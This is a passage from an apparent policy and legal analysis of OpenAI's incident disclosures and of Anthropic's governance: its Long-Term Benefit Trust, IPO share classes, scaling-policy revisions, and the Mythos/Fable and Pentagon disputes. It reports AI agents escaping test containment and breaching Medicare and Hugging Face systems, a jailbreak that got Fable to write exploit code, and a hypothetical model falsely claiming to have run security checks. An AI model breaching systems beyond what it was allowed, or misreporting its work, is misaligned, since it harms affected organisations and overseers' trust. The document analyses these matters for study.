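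If another intruder had used the same weakness on 1 September, Australia could argue that a prompt email would have prevented the second breach, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the first almost three weeks earlier. If nobody else used the weakness, the 29-day delay probably caused little loss that a court could measure.

Hugging Face suffered a serious breach, but OpenAI's role became public within about two days of the first suspicious activity that OpenAI acted on. Hugging Face therefore has a stronger complaint about the break-in than about the delay in disclosure. The Australian government has more reason to object to the delay, since Albanese himself called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

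Not telling the public about an incident is a separate problem from not telling the victim. OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market, and investors could compare its statements about security with the incidents it knew about. Under *Macquarie*, silence alone would not support a half-truth claim, but a statement that OpenAI had contained its agents could, if the company made it after its staff had recorded other escapes.

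The published admissions are mainly a source of evidence. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face gave plaintiffs the dates of the warnings and the staff's decision to continue. It also concluded that the safeguards in OpenAI's products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A plaintiff could quote that to show that OpenAI already had a suitable precaution and did not use it in the tests. OpenAI would answer that it had to disable some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The plaintiff might reply that OpenAI could have kept the monitoring and removed only the restrictions on the models.

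Plaintiffs could have obtained most of these facts in discovery. Having lawyers run the investigation might not have kept it confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report its lawyers had commissioned on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for its business. The alert and the decision to continue the test would have existed even if OpenAI had published nothing, but publication saved plaintiffs time and gave them useful phrases.

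### Whether candour or delay caused the trouble

The breaches appear to have caused most of OpenAI's legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission opened its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so probably before OpenAI began its regular reports in mid-September. The agency also sent demands to Anthropic, so OpenAI's late disclosures cannot fully explain the investigation. The European inquiries also cover both companies.

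OpenAI made things worse by delaying its disclosures. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long. Koch says that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. In his complaint, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details from his investigators. OpenAI would have avoided all these grievances by reporting each incident soon after finding it.

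Disclosure also carried legal risk. The alerts gave more than 100 organisations a reason to examine their systems and perhaps consult a lawyer, and some of them might never have discovered the agents' activity on their own. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits could respond to this episode by searching its old records less thoroughly. OpenAI found the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened, and only because it reviewed past runs.

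That strategy would have been risky, because outside researchers found the wiki messages and Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems. After either discovery, OpenAI would have faced questions about similar incidents, and if it had decided not to look for them, that could have supported a claim of wilful blindness. The reports about models that misbehaved only in training are safer to publish because they give outsiders little to sue over.

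The public record does not show that lawyers delayed any of these disclosures. OpenAI's reporting process allows it to withhold details because of legal obligations, but this general provision does not explain any particular delay. Altman responded, "we have not been as fast as we would have liked." OpenAI has not publicly explained why the warning took 29 days, though it may have needed time to check the Medicare finding, since it was searching an enormous number of runs for other victims.

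The Australian documents cannot settle the question because they record only what the government received and did. In Meta's case, the evidence came from messages in which researchers repeated their lawyers' advice. Bonta's lawsuit could produce similar evidence about OpenAI. Even if the legal advice remained privileged, the company would normally have to disclose when its staff drafted the warning to Services Australia and who reviewed it before it was sent.

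## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no nonprofit parent. They set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as a check on investors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated terms with OpenAI, but no attorney general negotiated the terms of the trust. The trust was still in place when Anthropic sold shares on the stock market in November 2026.

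### The trust's design

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". Anthropic spent two years revising the idea and announced the trust in September 2023. It reasoned that directors of a public benefit corporation are free to consider the public's interests but have little incentive to, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic therefore created a class of stock, Class T, that lets the trust, whose trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, elect and remove some of the directors.

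In its announcement, Anthropic said it expected the trust to intervene in extreme events, not in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trust could give the company's leaders a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. A finding that Claude misleads some customers might seem too ordinary for the trustees' attention.

Class T also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force in September 2026: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Neither example is a safety finding, but in its voluntary 2024 safety policy Anthropic promised to show the trust its assessment of a powerful new model before releasing it. Anthropic could rewrite that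 policy.

### The trustees and the board majority

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and three leaders of charitable organisations: Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah, who became chair. The trustees choose their own successors. They do so by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

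By October 2026 only Shah remained of the original five. Matheny and Christiano, who had the most experience of AI risk, left in late 2023 and in 2024 respectively. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) but had left by October. The other trustees were then Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

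The trust's share of the board grew in stages. An early charter gave it the right to elect a majority of the board by May 2027 or eight months after the board recorded $6 billion in funds raised, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised more than twice that by the end of 2024, so the trust probably held the right long before using it. The board later grew to seven seats, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to fill four.

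The trust filled its fourth board seat in April 2026 by electing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Its appointees then outnumbered the other directors four to three for about a month, until one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in late October. The trust's remaining directors were Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, and the other three were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its president, Daniela Amodei, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees let Dario Amodei decide any question on which he had no such conflict and their directors disagreed with the rest of the board.

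### The share classes

The company filed a preliminary prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
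| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to the filing, quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Class A stockholders generally cannot affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". They decide the result only when most of the co-founders cannot agree, because the Class F share then votes in the same proportions as Class A.

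The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Issuing new stock does not dilute the founders' extra votes. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The founders may also give it up ten years after the listing.

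The employees' votes matter most for one of the trust's four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the trust must name one of its directors as "designated". If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to an employee vote. Zinner also mentions that one seat requires extra approval.

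| Position | Who appoints | Who can remove or overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | The existing trustees | A large enough majority of stockholders can change or end the trust |
| Three of the trust's directors | The trust | The trust |
| The trust's designated director | The trust, unless the committee objects and employees vote no | The trust, subject to the same check if it alleges no misconduct |
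| Three other directors | The general vote, which the founders control | The general vote |
| Chief executive | The board | The board |

The trust therefore fully controls three of the seven board seats, one short of a majority. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is right about the seat that would give the trust a majority, but the trust can still replace its other three directors without anyone's consent. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, and many of them own stock that a costly safety decision could make less valuable.

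### How investors could end the trust

The investor override, which lets stockholders change or end the trust without the trustees' consent, has been in the design since 2023. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" for an experimental structure and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, but did not say what they were.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, got an earlier charter from Delaware and published its voting thresholds. His *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) reports that stockholders had two routes. One required 75% of the preferred stock's votes, excluding the first investment round, plus other approvals. The other required 85% of all voting stock, excluding the trust's own share. Changing the trust's terms in the charter also required the votes of 75% of the directors.

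Anthropic has since amended that charter. In the September 2026 version, loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust. The charter let them convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, but only if the trust agreed. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published.

For the listed company, 凤凰网 reports that ending the trust takes 85% of ordinary stockholders' votes once the founders' control has lapsed. The figure is plausible because it matches one of the two older thresholds. But 凤凰网 was summarising another outlet and did not quote the prospectus, so the figure is less certain than the share classes, which appear on the prospectus's cover. 凤凰网 also does not explain what is required to end the trust while the founders are still in control.

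If the threshold is 85%, investors would struggle to reach it against the founders' wishes. They could not reach it if the Class F share counted, because that share carries 50.1% of the general vote. If only Class A shares counted, the founders would still come close to blocking the vote alone. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million non-voting shares, which Lichtenberg puts at about 5% of the company, so there are 17 billion or 18 billion shares in all. About a third of these are non-voting shares held by Amazon, Google and the fund. That leaves at most 12 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own about one in seven. Their position will weaken if they keep their pledges to give away 80% of their equity.

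Low turnout makes the threshold even harder to reach if it applies to all shares and not only to those voted. Individual investors in US companies usually vote about 30% of their shares. When Anthropic was private, its largest investors could have organised such a vote with a few phone calls. Now they would have to reach a large number of shareholders they don't know, many of whom don't vote.

### A finding that would cost revenue

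Suppose Anthropic's researchers discover that Claude, when it writes software for businesses, sometimes says it has run security checks when it hasn't. Publishing the result would cost the company an estimated $2 billion in delayed contracts over the next year, and no law clearly requires the company to publish it.

Executives would decide first, including whether to tell the board. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who wrote about OpenAI's structure, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic's directors to decide questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. If the finding reached a full board, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three, either to publish it or to keep it private. On safety matters, OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only the mission, whereas Anthropic's are allowed to weigh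 the $2 billion against the benefit to customers and the public.

The trust cannot order publication itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They act by choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article published in German, says the trust can block important decisions and that its rules were undisclosed. But a veto can only stop Anthropic from doing something, and the wrong in this case is the company's failure to publish.

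The trustees' strongest move would be to replace directors who voted for silence. They could dismiss three at once. The new directors would then have to study the matter and use their own judgment, because Delaware law does not let those who elect directors dictate how those directors vote. If the designated director also favoured silence, the trust would need a fourth vote it could not be sure of getting, and the nominating committee could send the dispute to the employees. All this would take weeks. Threatening dismissal might work faster, since directors such as Hastings have reputations to protect.

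None of this can happen unless the trustees hear about the study, and the notice rights that loops describes do not clearly cover it. As a stockholder, the trust might be able to inspect formal board records under Delaware law, but those would not include a study that executives never sent to the board. The trust probably cannot sue over the directors' balancing duty, because that requires shares worth at least $2 million and its single share has no economic value. An ordinary investor could reach that minimum with about 22,500 shares at the price on Anthropic's second day of trading.

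### What the listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each. The offering and a private sale to suppliers and partners together raised nearly $120 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of this.

The prospectus exposed Anthropic to stricter liability than the fraud rule that applied to it as a private company. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a prospectus that contains a material misstatement or omits a material fact the law requires, without proving that anybody meant to deceive them. If the finding about Claude's security checks had been in Anthropic's files in October, and Anthropic had praised Claude's reliability in the prospectus without mentioning it, the company would have had little defence beyond arguing that the omission was immaterial or had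 not caused the investors' losses. Its directors are also personally liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so the trust's appointees to the board have a reason to ask the researchers what they know.

After the listing, Anthropic must also publish annual and quarterly reports that cover the main risks to its business and any known uncertainty likely to affect its results. This is much narrower than a duty to publish safety findings. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and for an uncertain event courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that pace. A loss of $2 billion would be about 3% of the yearly figure, and lawyers could argue over whether that is material. A flaw that drove 50 people to suicide but did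 not reduce sales might matter less to investors, at least until the families sued the company.

A company can face more legal risk from describing a risk as hypothetical than from leaving it out. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had left users' private data open to outside developers for about three years. Legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators. Google did not disclose the flaw, and its parent, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021) a federal appeals court let investors sue, because warning that something could happen may mislead investors if it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The same court hears appeals from San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

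Plaintiffs could compare many statements in Anthropic's risk factors with the company's own files. The risk factors fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that autonomous models might do harm at scale without human intervention. Its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and the company says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The filing also covers the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

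These warnings protect Anthropic against investors who later claim that nobody told them AI was dangerous, but less well if its researchers have already seen a particular model do what the filing says a model could do. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has reasons to play down that willingness even if it means to keep its promises, because investors do not pay more for a business that expects to turn away revenue.

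A listed company's share price reacts to a bad finding within minutes of its release, and investors' lawyers can use the size of the fall as a rough measure of damages. Suppose a company has misled investors about a flaw, and its share price drops by $4 when the truth comes out. If investors bought 50 million shares in the meantime and still hold them, their claim is worth about $200 million. If the company waits until they have bought 150 million, the claim is worth about $600 million. The law therefore gives a company a reason to disclose early once it has said something misleading, but not if it has said nothing about the flaw.

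Public stockholders don't control the election of Anthropic's directors, so they can't remove directors over the stock price. The price can still affect employees' pay and what the company must offer to raise more capital. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due within a year of 30 September. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google has no vote at Anthropic, but a disclosure that reduced revenue might also reduce the amount Google had to provide. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

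The listing also makes disagreements on the board harder to hide. A listed US company must report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's policies or practices, and its executives know this, the company must describe the disagreement in the report. A director who lost the vote on the Claude study could resign over it and force Anthropic to disclose something about why. Each director has this power independently of the trust.

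### Whether the trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman argued in May 2024 that the trust might be unable to do anything investors disliked. His post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* relied on the company's own account and on *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who had worked on the trust's design. Stockholders could apparently overrule, amend or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published how large a majority they needed. If that majority was low, or if a few large investors held most of the votes, directors would have known that the trust could not protect them. The lawyers had also written that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but Stein-Perlman could not tell what that meant in practice.

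He changed his mind only a little after reading the charter. He wrote that his concerns "all still stand in some form", but he was mildly reassured to find nothing worse.

Events since then have weakened part of his argument. The trust has elected directors to all four of its seats, though one later left. Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, but their stock is non-voting, so it cannot be used to vote the trust out unless they sell it to somebody who can vote. An 85% threshold, if that is the right figure, is also very hard to reach in a listed company. Investors are therefore now a smaller threat to the trust than the founders and employees.

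However, there is no public record of the trust removing a director or electing one whom Anthropic's management opposed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the trustees agree with management or are afraid to disagree.

The trustees' backgrounds also raise doubts about whether they could judge safety evidence. Morley and colleagues described them in 2023 as experts in AI and ethics. Three years later they were specialists in global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Stubbs has advised the government on science, and trustees like these could recognise an executive who was hiding something. But they would find it harder to judge whether a test result that management called minor was serious, and they would probably ask Anthropic's staff to explain it. Frazier called the choice of trustees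 "a gamble of sorts" on their character, but it is also a gamble on their expertise.

### Fried and Reiter's opposite worry

Fried and Reiter begin with the usual criticism that people appointed to guard a company's mission will give way to investors, business partners, founders and employees with equity. They accept that this can happen. But they call such guardians "agents without principals", because investors cannot replace them and nobody can pay them by results when the goal is as open-ended as helping humanity, so they may spend other people's money on bad decisions. In the worst case, which the paper calls "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission. OpenAI's board in 2023 is one of the paper's two examples of this.

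The other is Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its left-wing politics. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought it in 2000 and agreed to let it have its own board, to reassure people who feared that a multinational would abandon the company's causes. Independent directors controlled the board and chose their own successors. They had the final word on the company's "social mission" and brand integrity, while Unilever ran its finances and operations.

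The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors, led by their chair, Anuradha Mittal, decided over Unilever's objections to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence. They said selling ice cream there was inconsistent with the company's values. In response, customers organised boycotts of Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, several US states sold their Unilever investments, and an activist investor got involved. Lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel, including three between the directors and the company's owner.

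Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned. The dispute was not the only cause, as investors had also reacted badly in January 2022 to Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for the consumer health business of GSK, a drug company.

The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever permanently gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Before the announcement, the licence had been due to expire. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, so the directors could no longer affect the rest of its business. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors hurt the investors and guaranteed the sales they had tried to stop. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one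 of the disputes in the paper.

Ben & Jerry's most resembles an AI lab in having a vague mission. The "long-term benefit of humanity" could justify almost anything, and trustees who answer to nobody might read their own politics into it, as Unilever thought Mittal had done at Ben & Jerry's. The comparison is weaker on how the guardians act. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a decision about the brand themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to persuade directors or replace them, and those directors must consider stockholders' financial interests. The extra step makes both rash and timely decisions less likely.

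The case can also be read as showing that the guardians had too little power. On this reading, Mittal and her colleagues failed because Unilever controlled operations and could arrange the sales without them, much as Microsoft and the staff could undo the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive. Letting investors dismiss the guardians would have spared Unilever some of its losses but would not have helped the mission.

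Nobody can reverse the publication of a safety finding, whereas Unilever could restore the ice cream sales and OpenAI's board could rehire Altman. If Anthropic's directors published the study of Claude's security checks and the trust or the founders replaced them the next day, customers would still know to run the checks themselves. The mission could still suffer if the lost $2 billion went to a developer that tested its models less carefully, or if attackers learned from the study which software to try first. Fried and Reiter argue that when one company gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, rivals without guardians will rush to take it.

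Fried and Reiter count only three companies that had both investors and guardians with a mission sharply at odds with profit. Two of the three had a crisis, but three cases are too few to estimate how often such guardians fail. Fried and Reiter rate Anthropic's arrangement as less risky for investors because a supermajority can dismiss the trustees, a power they call a "kill switch". They concede that this also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They were writing in May 2026, before the listing. If dismissing the trustees now takes 85% of a widely scattered class of stock, investors have less protection against the trust than Fried and Reiter assumed, and the trustees have less reason to fear investors when a finding threatens revenue.

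## Anthropic's safety commitments under commercial and government pressure

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace Anthropic's directors, but the company's most specific safety promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that the board can rewrite after consulting the trustees. The first version, published in September 2023, required safeguards that depended on what a model could do. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic promised stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model. It also promised not to train or release such models until that protection was ready.

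### Why a threshold discourages the finding

A company's own safety promises can make it lose revenue, at least temporarily, for finding out that a model is dangerous, even if no court is involved. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would bring in $500 million a month, and that the safeguards the company has promised for models above a danger threshold would take six months to build. If the company concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it postpones $3 billion in sales. If the tests are inconclusive and the company may sell the model during a further four-month study, it takes in $2 billion in that time, whatever the study finds.

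The company could instead promise to show that a model is below the threshold before selling it. Inconclusive test results would then block the sale, just as bad results would. The company would therefore have a reason to pay for better tests, but also a reason to accept weak evidence of safety.

In October 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In May 2025, it switched on its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, without being sure that it had to. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and the results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous.

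In that case Anthropic did not give in to the incentive to find no danger. But the safeguards, mainly programs that block dangerous requests and answers, were ready and came at what Anthropic called a reasonable cost. The requirements at the next levels would have been much harder to meet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that reaching those levels would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later revision of the policy, has said that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

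### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The main changes were these:

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless a competitor is about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause, but a promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against state-backed theft of a model | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
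| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | A model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Future safeguards | Requirements that Anthropic had largely left undefined | A published list of goals that are not binding |
| Reporting on risk | Documents on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

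The old policy already contained the exception for competitors. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic later widened it. The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It published three further versions of the policy by the end of May and a fourth in July.

Anthropic's main argument for the revision was that pausing while others continued might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that it might be unable to keep some of its old promises alone. The RAND Corporation had judged that nobody could yet stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, and that stopping them would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act by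 the time models became this dangerous, but US politics had moved towards prioritising competitiveness and growth.

Williams and Freund object that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading developer would have shown everyone that it took the danger seriously. A report that admits a high risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to cause the same alarm. Other companies might also weaken their own policies and leave out the new reports. Some critics complained that Anthropic had let them believe the promise was binding.

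Williams and Freund nevertheless became more favourable to the revision as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honour. This fairly defends Anthropic's honesty in February 2026, but it supports much of the critics' case about the preceding two and a half years. Anthropic could have kept the promise until a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. It would then have had to pause or publicly invoke the exception, and outsiders would have seen which it chose.

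The revision lets Anthropic's staff write that a model poses a high risk without forcing the company to stop selling it. But a Risk Report that called the danger high and explained why Anthropic went ahead would still help an injured plaintiff claim punitive damages. Anthropic lists trade secrets, privacy, public safety and legal compliance among its reasons for cutting material from the public version. The list does not include fear of lawsuits, but it is not exhaustive.

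Outside reviewers must examine a report only if it covers a very capable model and Anthropic has cut something important from it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each report, then send it to the board and the trust. The board and the trustees must approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway. The trustees therefore have a formal say when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest, but only if executives admit that they are relying on that argument.

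### The limited release of Mythos

Six weeks after the revision, Anthropic held back a model that it could have sold widely. Mythos, which it announced in April 2026, could find unknown weaknesses in software that experts had examined for decades, and combine them into working attacks without human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could repair their systems before criminals acquired similar tools. It then added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies. Anthropic called the programme Glasswing.

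Anthropic did not offer the public a version of this technology until 9 June, when it released Fable 5. It has not said how much revenue it gave up in those two months. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It made the filters strict enough to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the data retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz lists the rule among the possible reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, though revenue still rose by 45% in three months.

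The restraint also helped Anthropic commercially, because publicly calling a model too dangerous to sell is a powerful advertisement for it. Foreign governments and businesses were soon clamouring for access. Anthropic also had a legal reason for caution. If it had sold a tool that it knew could break into banks, it would have struggled to defend a negligence claim by a bank. But a company interested only in quick revenue could have released Mythos with weaker filters and kept quiet about what it could do.

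The scaling policy leaves decisions about releasing models to the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy. The trustees' role in the Mythos decision is unclear.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later sought new terms that would let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

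In February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American business. The designation barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers (Fortune, 2026).

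The contract's maximum value was only about 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The larger danger was that contractors would stop buying from Anthropic altogether. Its executives told a court in March that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. They were asking the court for relief, so they had a reason to choose a high estimate, and the company's later growth suggests that most customers stayed. Anthropic also won admirers by standing up to the Pentagon, and its app rose to the top of Apple's US chart.

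Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

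Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence that it accepts losses to keep its principles. It knew what the Pentagon wanted and refused despite an explicit threat. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards, so the refusal did not stop the department from getting AI. Under the reasoning in the revised scaling policy, that might have been a reason to give in.

### The June 2026 export-control order

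Anthropic's relations with the government had begun to recover when it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

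Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

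Officials spent hours the next day trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it 90 minutes to do so. That evening the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality and employed many foreigners itself, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

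The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic has not published the revenue it lost. Mowshowitz's figures imply that the whole company took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $2.4 billion in 19 days. The loss was probably a small part of that $2.4 billion, because the two models had been on sale for only three days and customers could still use older ones. The threat to the planned stock market listing was more serious. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would have had to consider whether the government might switch off Anthropic's products again.

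Anthropic refused to withdraw a product over a safety finding that it considered minor, and its later tests support that judgement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents.

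A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic, instead of dismissing the problem, had moved to fix it or paused access. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

### Whether Anthropic's disclosures prompted the order

Amazon found the jailbreak and Jassy reported it, so Anthropic's own disclosures did not trigger the order. Officials had other grievances. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The company widely named in news reports denied having any. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency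 controls before Fable's release.

But Anthropic's disclosures probably made the order more likely. The company had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public, and an administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not match Mythos. Officials would have had less reason to treat a modest jailbreak as an emergency if they had known nothing about the capabilities behind Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had also warned at launch that no developer could make a model completely jailbreak-proof. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that an official later held this against the company, complaining that it knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

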